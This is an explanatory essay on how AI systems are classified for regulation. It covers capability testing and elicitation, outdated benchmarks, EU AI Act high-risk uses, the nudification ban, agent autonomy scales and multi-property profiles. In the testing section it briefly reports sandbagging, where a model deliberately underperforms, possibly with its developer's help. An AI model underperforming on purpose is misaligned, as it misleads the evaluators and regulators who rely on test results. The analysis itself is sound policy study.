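A capability score describes a model in a particular setup. A language model with a calculator makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, and one with web search can answer questions about events after its training. Burden and colleagues point out that without any interface a language model is an "inert matrix". If t stands for the tools, prompts and time that testers allow, the score of a model m is a(m, t).

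So the distinction between models and systems also matters for testing. If testers use the bare model, they will underestimate what customers can do with it. If they add tools, they have to decide which ones, and a customer may later connect one the testers didn't think of, such as the parcel company's booking software.

The prompt alone can make a large difference to a model's measured capability. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its earlier safety tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model. These included best-of-N, where testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but it began to track such gaps. METR found that seven of the twelve developers' policies covered elicitation, the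 effort to bring out a model's full ability.

Measured capability also depends on how long a test lets a model work, since a test that stops after an hour can't measure what the model could do in a week. OpenAI said that its models' growing ability to work on their own for long periods made brute-force attacks more feasible, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

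If a model passes a test honestly, it has the ability, but a model with the ability may still fail because of a poor prompt. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer has a reason to help it do so if a high score brings legal duties.

These problems are manageable for a legal category. Burden and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix the tools and settings in advance, use the same ones for every model, publish their test scripts, check that results hold when questions are slightly reworded, and restrict access to the test sets. This wouldn't reveal the most a model could do, but it would treat developers equally. For dangerous abilities, detecting them matters more than fairness, so it is better to test with the strongest setup available and act while a model is still some margin below the threshold. Google DeepMind's tracked levels provide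 some of that margin.

### Tests that go out of date

In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises, and in November its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test meant to be hard for AI, and models now reach near-perfect scores within months on tests that their designers expected to last for years. Once every model scores close to 100%, a test can't distinguish between them. Models may also have seen the questions during training, which raises their scores without any gain in ability.

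ADeLe partly solves the problem of benchmarks becoming too easy. Its scale rates how demanding questions are, so evaluators can replace easy questions with harder ones and keep measuring on the same scale. Burden and colleagues show that ability scores still separated the largest models after their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks levelled off. The OECD similarly argues that its own scales stay stable because human abilities change very little. Both approaches still need people to write questions that the best models fail and to judge how hard those questions are, and few people can do either at the top of the scale.

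Results can also remain in use long after the models they describe have been replaced. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) criticise how researchers and policymakers use job exposure scores from 2023, which estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model could help with. The scores are still central to debates about the future of work, although they reflect the AI of 2023.

Burden and colleagues recommend recalibrating the threshold periodically as models improve. At a threshold of 4.0, four of their fifteen models qualify, so by the formula used earlier for labels, the category gives about 0.84 bits of information. As models improve, nearly all will pass and the figure will fall towards zero. Raising the threshold would restore the information but exclude models that qualified the year before, even though they can still do everything they did then. If the aim is to give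 a basic set of duties to every general-purpose model, it doesn't matter that almost every new model qualifies. Similarly, a threshold for dangerous abilities should stay at the level where those abilities become dangerous, however many models pass it.

### The same scores for four products

A capability test of the shared model gives the same result for all four products. The result helps decide what the model's developer must do, but it is much less useful for tasks that depend on the product.

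Sorting by measured capability doesn't help choose a supervisor for the credit scorer, because the scores don't cover credit. It helps with the misuse part of a threat list, since a model that scores badly on hacking exercises gives an attacker little help with hacking. But it doesn't show who can alter the hospital's stored scans. It also can't replace an accuracy standard, because a hospital needs to know how often the tool misses a collapsed lung. By definition, a model with ability 4 fails half the tasks at level 4, and in the made-up example it also failed one in ten at level 2.

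The four domains are also a problem for the hospital because they exclude visual processing. A model can be rated competent in every domain based on written questions alone and still read X-rays badly. Leaving out vision is reasonable for a test of generality, but a buyer might not realise that "competent" refers only to performance on text.

Higher ability also raises some risks and lowers others. A more capable model can give more help to someone trying to break into a computer network, but it probably makes fewer mistakes in a radiology report. A single scale from low to high can't represent both risks, so the developers' policies are right to limit their thresholds to abilities that matter for misuse or loss of control.

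Defenders of capability tests can reply that they never meant the scores to settle such questions. The OECD says its indicators are "too broad for evaluating specific AI applications". ADeLe's predictor could help somewhat. The hospital could grade the demands of its own reporting tasks and get a forecast of which ones the model would fail. To include the visual tasks, someone would have to write a rubric for them. The hospital would still have to check the forecast against real scans, and an AUROC of 0.85 is too low to rely on when deciding which reports a radiologist can skip.

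## Sorting by use, autonomy and setting

The four products share a model, so they share its test scores. They differ in what people use them for, who depends on the results and what the software can do without human approval. Deployment-based classification sorts AI by these differences. It puts the bank's new credit scorer and its old regression scorecard in the same category because both are used to judge loan applicants.

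### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics, such as recognising emotions from faces
2. critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water and electricity
3. education, such as marking exams
4. employment, such as sorting job applications
5. essential services, such as credit, public benefits and emergency calls
6. law enforcement
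7. migration, asylum and border control
8. courts and elections

A system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed under these headings, whatever model it runs on. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but the entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The bank could therefore run the same model on the same account histories in a credit-scoring product and a fraud-detection product, and only the first would be high-risk, a difference that a classification by technique could not capture.

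The credit scorer is the only one of the four products that clearly falls under Annex III. The X-ray tool is also high-risk, but because it is a medical device that needs independent testing under EU product law. Gowling WLG, a law firm, warns that many organisations underestimate how much of their software the Act covers because they look only at regulated products.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

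Under the draft, a person's involvement in the decision doesn't affect the category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human oversight doesn't change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The bank's scorer stays high-risk even if a loan officer makes every final decision.

Splitting a product into parts doesn't help either. The Act exempts some systems that play only a minor role, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. A bank might try to use this exemption by having one program copy figures from payslips, a second add up debts and a third rank the applicants. According to a passage quoted by Enzai, a company that writes about AI compliance, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". Parts that would be exempt on their own lose the exemption if the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agents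 that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

A list of uses can go out of date, much as the 2021 list of techniques did. The Commission must review Annex III every year and, under certain conditions, can add uses without a new law. Uses should still last longer on a list than techniques. Lenders assessed borrowers long before computers, so "creditworthiness" will probably still be a relevant category in twenty years.

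Few AI laws target only uses. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of five sets of rules, classifies those of the EU, Canada and Brazil as hybrids that target both uses and technology. It describes the Chinese and American rules as focused on technology, but President Trump has since revoked the executive order it used as its American example.

### Sixteen activities

NIST has a list of uses with no legal consequences. Theofanos, Choong and Jensen (2024), in *AI Use Taxonomy*, sort AI by what it contributes to a person's task. They began with common uses in industry, adjusted the list, and checked it against catalogues of AI projects at NIST and across the federal government. They ended up with sixteen activities, which they intend to be independent of both technique and field:

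- content creation, content synthesis, information retrieval and digital assistance
- prediction, recommendation, decision making and personalisation
- detection, monitoring, image analysis and discovery
- process automation, performance improvement, robotic automation and vehicular automation

One task can combine several activities. The four products might come out like this:

| Product | Activities |
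|---|---|
| Bank's credit scorer | Prediction, recommendation, content creation |
| Hospital X-ray tool | Image analysis, detection, content creation |
| Parcel telephone agent | Digital assistance, information retrieval, process automation |
| General chat assistant | Potentially all except robotic and vehicular automation |

The first three rows describe the products better than "generative AI" does. The fourth row has the same problem as "generative AI", because its label covers nearly everything and so gives little information about the product.

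The list isn't entirely independent of technique. "Image analysis" is defined by a kind of data, so the bank's product arguably gains a fourth activity when applicants start photographing their payslips. Theofanos and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of automation that need a physical machine are similarly odd, and include them for completeness.

Theofanos and colleagues designed the taxonomy mainly to help with measurement. Monitoring a forest for fires needs different measures from recommending a film, but a good way to measure monitoring in one field may work in another. Evaluating a system that performs several activities would require combining measures, which they leave to future research. The provider of the X-ray tool has the same difficulty with the vision and language standards.

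### The argument for regulating uses

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should generally decide which AI systems to target based on what the systems do and the consequences. They start with older, task-specific systems. Software that screens job applicants, borrowers or tenants helps someone make a decision about a person, so all three uses raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. One set of rules, such as a right to notice and an explanation, can sensibly cover them all.

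General-purpose models have no such common function. A lender that uses one may discriminate. A company that uses one to write children's stories risks unsuitable content and violations of other people's creative rights. Lawyers risk invented facts and leaks of client information, and programmers risk security holes. These uses have the technology in common, so a rule for all of them has to rely on technical properties such as the model's size or training compute, which are easy to measure but often predict harm poorly. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

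A rule based on a technical property can miss cheap systems that do damage, such as bots that spread misinformation, and catch harmless ones that need a lot of compute, such as climate models. It also encourages evasion. EU law on genetically modified organisms targeted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations instead. Wang and colleagues say the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

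In their view, testing a model before release doesn't solve the problem, because its behaviour depends on later fine-tuning, on prompts and on the people and organisations that use it. They criticise SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, for requiring developers to assess in advance whether a model could enable critical harm.

They also want regulators to look beyond the companies that build and sell AI, at what they call the risk chain. This is the sequence of steps by which an intention becomes a harm. For a biological weapon, the steps run from an idea to data such as a pathogen's genome, then to a live organism, and finally to growing, testing and spreading it. For each step, regulators would ask:

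1. What stops people now? It might be a lack of knowledge, money, materials or equipment.
2. Which existing laws depend on that obstacle?
3. Does AI weaken it, for example by merging steps, suggesting unregulated materials or saving time?

If AI mostly removes the need for expertise, someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and a laboratory, so officials can screen orders for dangerous biological materials and license the researchers who handle them. These checks work whichever model the attacker used, including one like ESM3 that the EU's category probably leaves out.

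### Dangers that no single use reveals

Schwab and colleagues argue for placing duties on developers because a model can have dangerous abilities that don't show up in any one product. Rules for a single use, such as parcel delivery, don't require anyone to look for those abilities.

Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They would allow rules based on technical properties as a last resort, when three conditions hold:

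1. Rules on uses and effects would be impractical.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

Supporters of rules for AI models compare catastrophic misuse to a nuclear accident, where it makes no sense to wait for the damage before acting. They also argue that the few large developers who control the models everyone else depends on shouldn't escape responsibility for what happens later. Both supporters and critics accept some rules for models, but they disagree about how many risks justify them.

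The answer probably depends on the rest of the risk chain. In biology, several steps happen in a laboratory, so officials can control things other than the model. In hacking, nearly every step happens on a computer. An attacker needs an internet connection and a target, and the main obstacle was often skill, which a capable model supplies. Apart from the target's own defences, the model is one of the few places where anyone can intervene, so the case for duties on its developer is much stronger than in biology. A test of hacking ability, like the ones in developers' own safety policies, would be a better trigger for those duties than training compute because it measures the danger more directly.

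Nobody can tell from the model alone whether a bank will treat loan applicants unfairly, because that depends on the data, the prompt and what the loan officers do with the model's score.

### A chat assistant with no declared purpose

Rules based on use require someone to define the use. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, since people can use them for anything. The firm reasons that users define the intended purpose by choosing the use, so a user who chooses a high-risk one may take on the provider's duties. This fits awkwardly with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use intended by the *provider*.

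The European Commission starts from what the provider tells its customers. Under its draft, an assistant is high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently limit its use, because its intended purpose then includes high-risk uses. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising shows a recruiter using the product to sort applications.

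This places an assistant with no stated purpose, which previously fit no category, in the strict category by default. Its provider would have to show that it is accurate on tasks the provider can't list in advance, so most providers will probably prefer to exclude high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. Classification would then depend largely on documents. Two assistants with the same model and functions could fall into different categories because one company worded its marketing more carefully.

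A provider has another reason to write the exclusion. When a bank turns a chat assistant into a credit scorer, it takes on the provider's duties, and the July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the bank documentation, warn it of known limitations and allow it technical access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which leaves the bank with the duties but without that help.

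That is fair to a provider whose customer ignored a plain warning. But if every developer adopts the same clause, the duty to help will rarely apply to general assistants. The clause also doesn't stop the manager of a small firm from pasting twenty CVs into the assistant and asking for the best three. The firm may then have become the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody there has heard of Annex III.

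### A ban based on foreseeable output

EU legislators classified systems with no particular purpose in another way when they banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people, as well as child sexual abuse material.

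A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- Making such material is what the system is for.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Write I for "intended", F for "foreseeable" and G for "adequately guarded". A system is then banned if

I or (F and not G).

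The first case depends on intended purpose, as Annex III does. The second covers a general image generator even if its developer never intended it to be used to make fake nude images of a colleague, so neither the technique nor the advertised purpose determines whether it applies.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Filters that were adequate in 2026 may therefore not be in 2028, even if nobody has changed the system.

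For an organisation that uses the system, only the purpose of that use matters, so an advertising agency may use a badly protected image generator to draw cars. Accidental output is not an offence, and the ban does not cover cartoons, images made with the person's explicit consent or edits that reveal nothing more than the original. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

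Wang and colleagues had suggested that such images might justify a technology-specific rule, because anyone can make them immediately, cheaply and in large numbers, and they are hard to remove afterwards. Their example was a duty to put filters in image generators. The EU's looser rule lets providers choose the method, but this makes it harder to know in advance what is enough. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban began.

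The rule is weakest for models that anyone can download. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The 50 include eight members, all women, whose manipulated images were live on the sites, and another 22 whose biographies or portraits appeared beside links to undressing tools. Many other results were leftovers in search indexes.

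Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover those pages and the misuse of downloadable models. The ban already covers a company that turns such a model into an undressing app, because that is the app's purpose. The model's original developer may not be in breach if it built in safeguards and someone else removed them through a significant modification. A private person who does this at home is not a "deployer" under the Act, so the matter is left to criminal law.

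The model behind the four products answers in writing or speech, so the ban hardly affects it, unless the model can imitate a real person's voice. If the developer adds image generation, the chat assistant will need safeguards, although its declared purpose hasn't changed. The parcel agent runs on the same upgraded model, but callers can't receive pictures over the telephone, so such images are not a foreseeable result of using it.

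### Scales for agents

Annex III sorts software by subject and gives little weight to whether it can act on its own. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 sort agents by that ability instead.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the person:

| Level | Person's role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent when needed |
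| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves particular steps |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. A company can run the most capable model at level 1, the lowest, or an incompetent one at level 5, the highest, though the latter would be unwise. The level therefore belongs to the product and can't be determined by testing the model alone.

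The scale is harder to apply when an agent deals with more than one person. Someone who phones a parcel company directs its agent at every step, much like an operator. The company's staff may see only a log the next morning, which makes them observers at best. The company's role seems the better one to record, because it is responsible for mistakes.

Autonomy is also an incomplete guide to harm. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. For example, a program that plays a board game can choose every move itself but affect nothing outside the game.

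Under Singapore's 2026 framework for agents, companies should consider autonomy together with access and reversibility. Access includes which sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, and whether it can change records or only read them. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo what the agent did.

An example with made-up numbers shows why these matter. Suppose an agent gets a share p of its actions wrong, each mistake costs L, and the company can recover a share r of the cost. The average loss per action is

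p × L × (1 − r).

Two agents work without approval, and each makes a mistake once in every hundred actions. One moves delivery dates, where a mistake costs €10 and the company can undo 90% of the loss. The other pays refunds of €500, and the company recovers only 20% of the money when a refund goes to the wrong person.

| Agent | Calculation | Average loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| Moves delivery dates | 0.01 × 10 × 0.1 | €0.01 |
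| Pays refunds | 0.01 × 500 × 0.8 | €4.00 |

The second agent costs 400 times as much at the same level of autonomy and error rate. Human approval lowers the error rate, but only if the person reads what they are approving. Some losses have no price, and an average hides rare disasters.

### Describing a system by several properties

Use, autonomy, access and foreseeable output all matter for something, so a single scale will always leave out one that somebody needs. Multi-property classification records a value for each of several properties. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) is the best-known example, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) refers readers to it. It has five dimensions:

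| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| People and planet | Who uses the system, whom it affects, and whether they can opt out |
| Economic context | The sector, the business function and the scale of use |
| Data and input | Where the data came from, who collected them, and whether they are personal |
| AI model | The type of model and how developers built it |
| Task and output | What the system does, and how far it acts by itself |

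Technique, in the fourth row, remains one of the five dimensions. An uninformative value there matters little when the other four are informative.

The OECD published the framework before ChatGPT came out, and some of its rows are hard to fill in for products built on general-purpose models. The bank can describe the loan applications it feeds into its scorer, but it doesn't know what data the developer trained the model on. The chat assistant's sector is whichever one its user works in.

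The EU's codes for testing organisations, which combine a product code with a technology code, have a different weakness. Older machine learning has separate technology codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video, but all systems based on generative AI or general-purpose models share one code, AIH 0301. The hospital's tool would get AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0301. Unlike the technology code for older image classifiers, AIH 0301 doesn't require the testing organisation to know about images, so that expertise has to come with the product code.

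A profile can also describe a change to a model. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) classify 48 ways of adapting a model after its initial training. They say that people use "fine-tuning" for several different things and that a single hierarchy forces arbitrary choices, so they ask six questions about each technique instead.

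Suppose the hospital fine-tuned its model with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on without changing the original weights. The middle column follows their profile of LoRA, and the last column covers the same questions for the bank's prompt.

| Question | Hospital's LoRA fine-tuning | Bank's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The model's parameters | The text the model receives |
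| Why? | To specialise, at low cost | To specialise |
| What data does it need? | A small labelled set | None, or a few examples |
| How long does it last? | Permanently | One request, or as long as the bank keeps the prompt in its settings |
| How much of the model does it affect? | A part, which the hospital can swap out | None of its structure |
| What kind of model? | Multimodal language model | The same |

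The EU's rule on who becomes the provider of a modified model depends on how much compute the modification used. Afdideh and colleagues cite an argument that this rule misses methods that use little compute but have large effects. Two examples that need almost no compute are knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. A description of what changed and for how long would at least alert an inspector to such modifications.

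Whether a change needs new approval depends on the product's purpose and risks, not on the profile. The profile also leaves out controls around the model, such as output filters and human review. If the hospital let its tool clear normal scans without a radiologist, none of the six answers would change.

### Profiles of two products

A full profile therefore needs properties of the model, the product and the setting. Here is one for the X-ray tool and the parcel agent, with the job each property helps with:

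| Property | Hospital X-ray tool | Parcel telephone agent | Helps to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Draft reports on X-rays and CT scans | Answer customers and move deliveries | Supervisor, standards |
| Product law | Medical device | None in particular | Supervisor |
| Who made the model and the product | Makes no difference | Decides between the AI Office and a national authority | Supervisor |
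| Activities | Image analysis, detection, content creation | Digital assistance, information retrieval, process automation | Standards |
| Inputs, and who controls them | Stored scans; staff, and anyone who can alter the files | Speech; any caller | Threats, standards |
| Access | Reads scans, writes drafts | Reads parcel records, changes delivery dates | Threats |
| Autonomy | A radiologist signs every report | Acts without approval | Threats |
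| Reversibility | Easy before signing, perhaps impossible after treatment | Easy until the van leaves | Threats |
| People affected | Patients, who may not know about the tool | Customers and recipients | Threats, standards |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuned, lasting | Prompt and tools, easy to change | When to test again |
| Model | Multimodal and general-purpose | The same | The developer's duties; threats |

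The model row is identical for the two products, and it contains everything a technique label would record. It still helps identify threats, because a model that takes instructions as text is open to prompt injection. But it doesn't help anyone choose a supervisor for the X-ray tool or an accuracy measure for the agent.

In the notation used so far, a single category c(s) had to settle every consequence. A profile replaces it with a list of values x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and each job q uses only the values it needs:

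d_q(x) = f_q(xᵢ for i in S_q),

where S_q is the set of properties that matter for job q. A change to one property then affects only the jobs that use it. If the parcel company moves its agent from the telephone to text chat, the inputs change. Its security team should look at the threats again, and a test of speech recognition no longer applies. The supervisor stays the same. If the company replaces the model with a rival's, the supervisor may change while the delivery tests stay as they were, although somebody should run them again.

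This is workable as long as S_q stays small. Eleven properties with only three possible values each give 3¹¹ = 177,147 profiles, and no legislator can write a rule for each. The supervisor rule in Article 75 already uses several properties, and companies have to read it carefully to find out who supervises them.

Someone also has to fill in the profile and keep it accurate. The provider knows the model and the instructions, but only the hospital knows whether its radiologists still look at every scan or have begun to sign drafts unread. A provider's profile could still list human approval years after radiologists stopped checking the drafts. The bank sees how its loan officers use the score but depends on its supplier for most of the rows about the model.

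The chat assistant has an open purpose, covers nearly every activity on NIST's list, and could affect anyone. Some rows of its profile are still useful. Who supervises the assistant depends on who makes the model and the product, and its tools and permissions determine which attacks matter most. But even a full profile doesn't help to choose an accuracy standard while the purpose is open.
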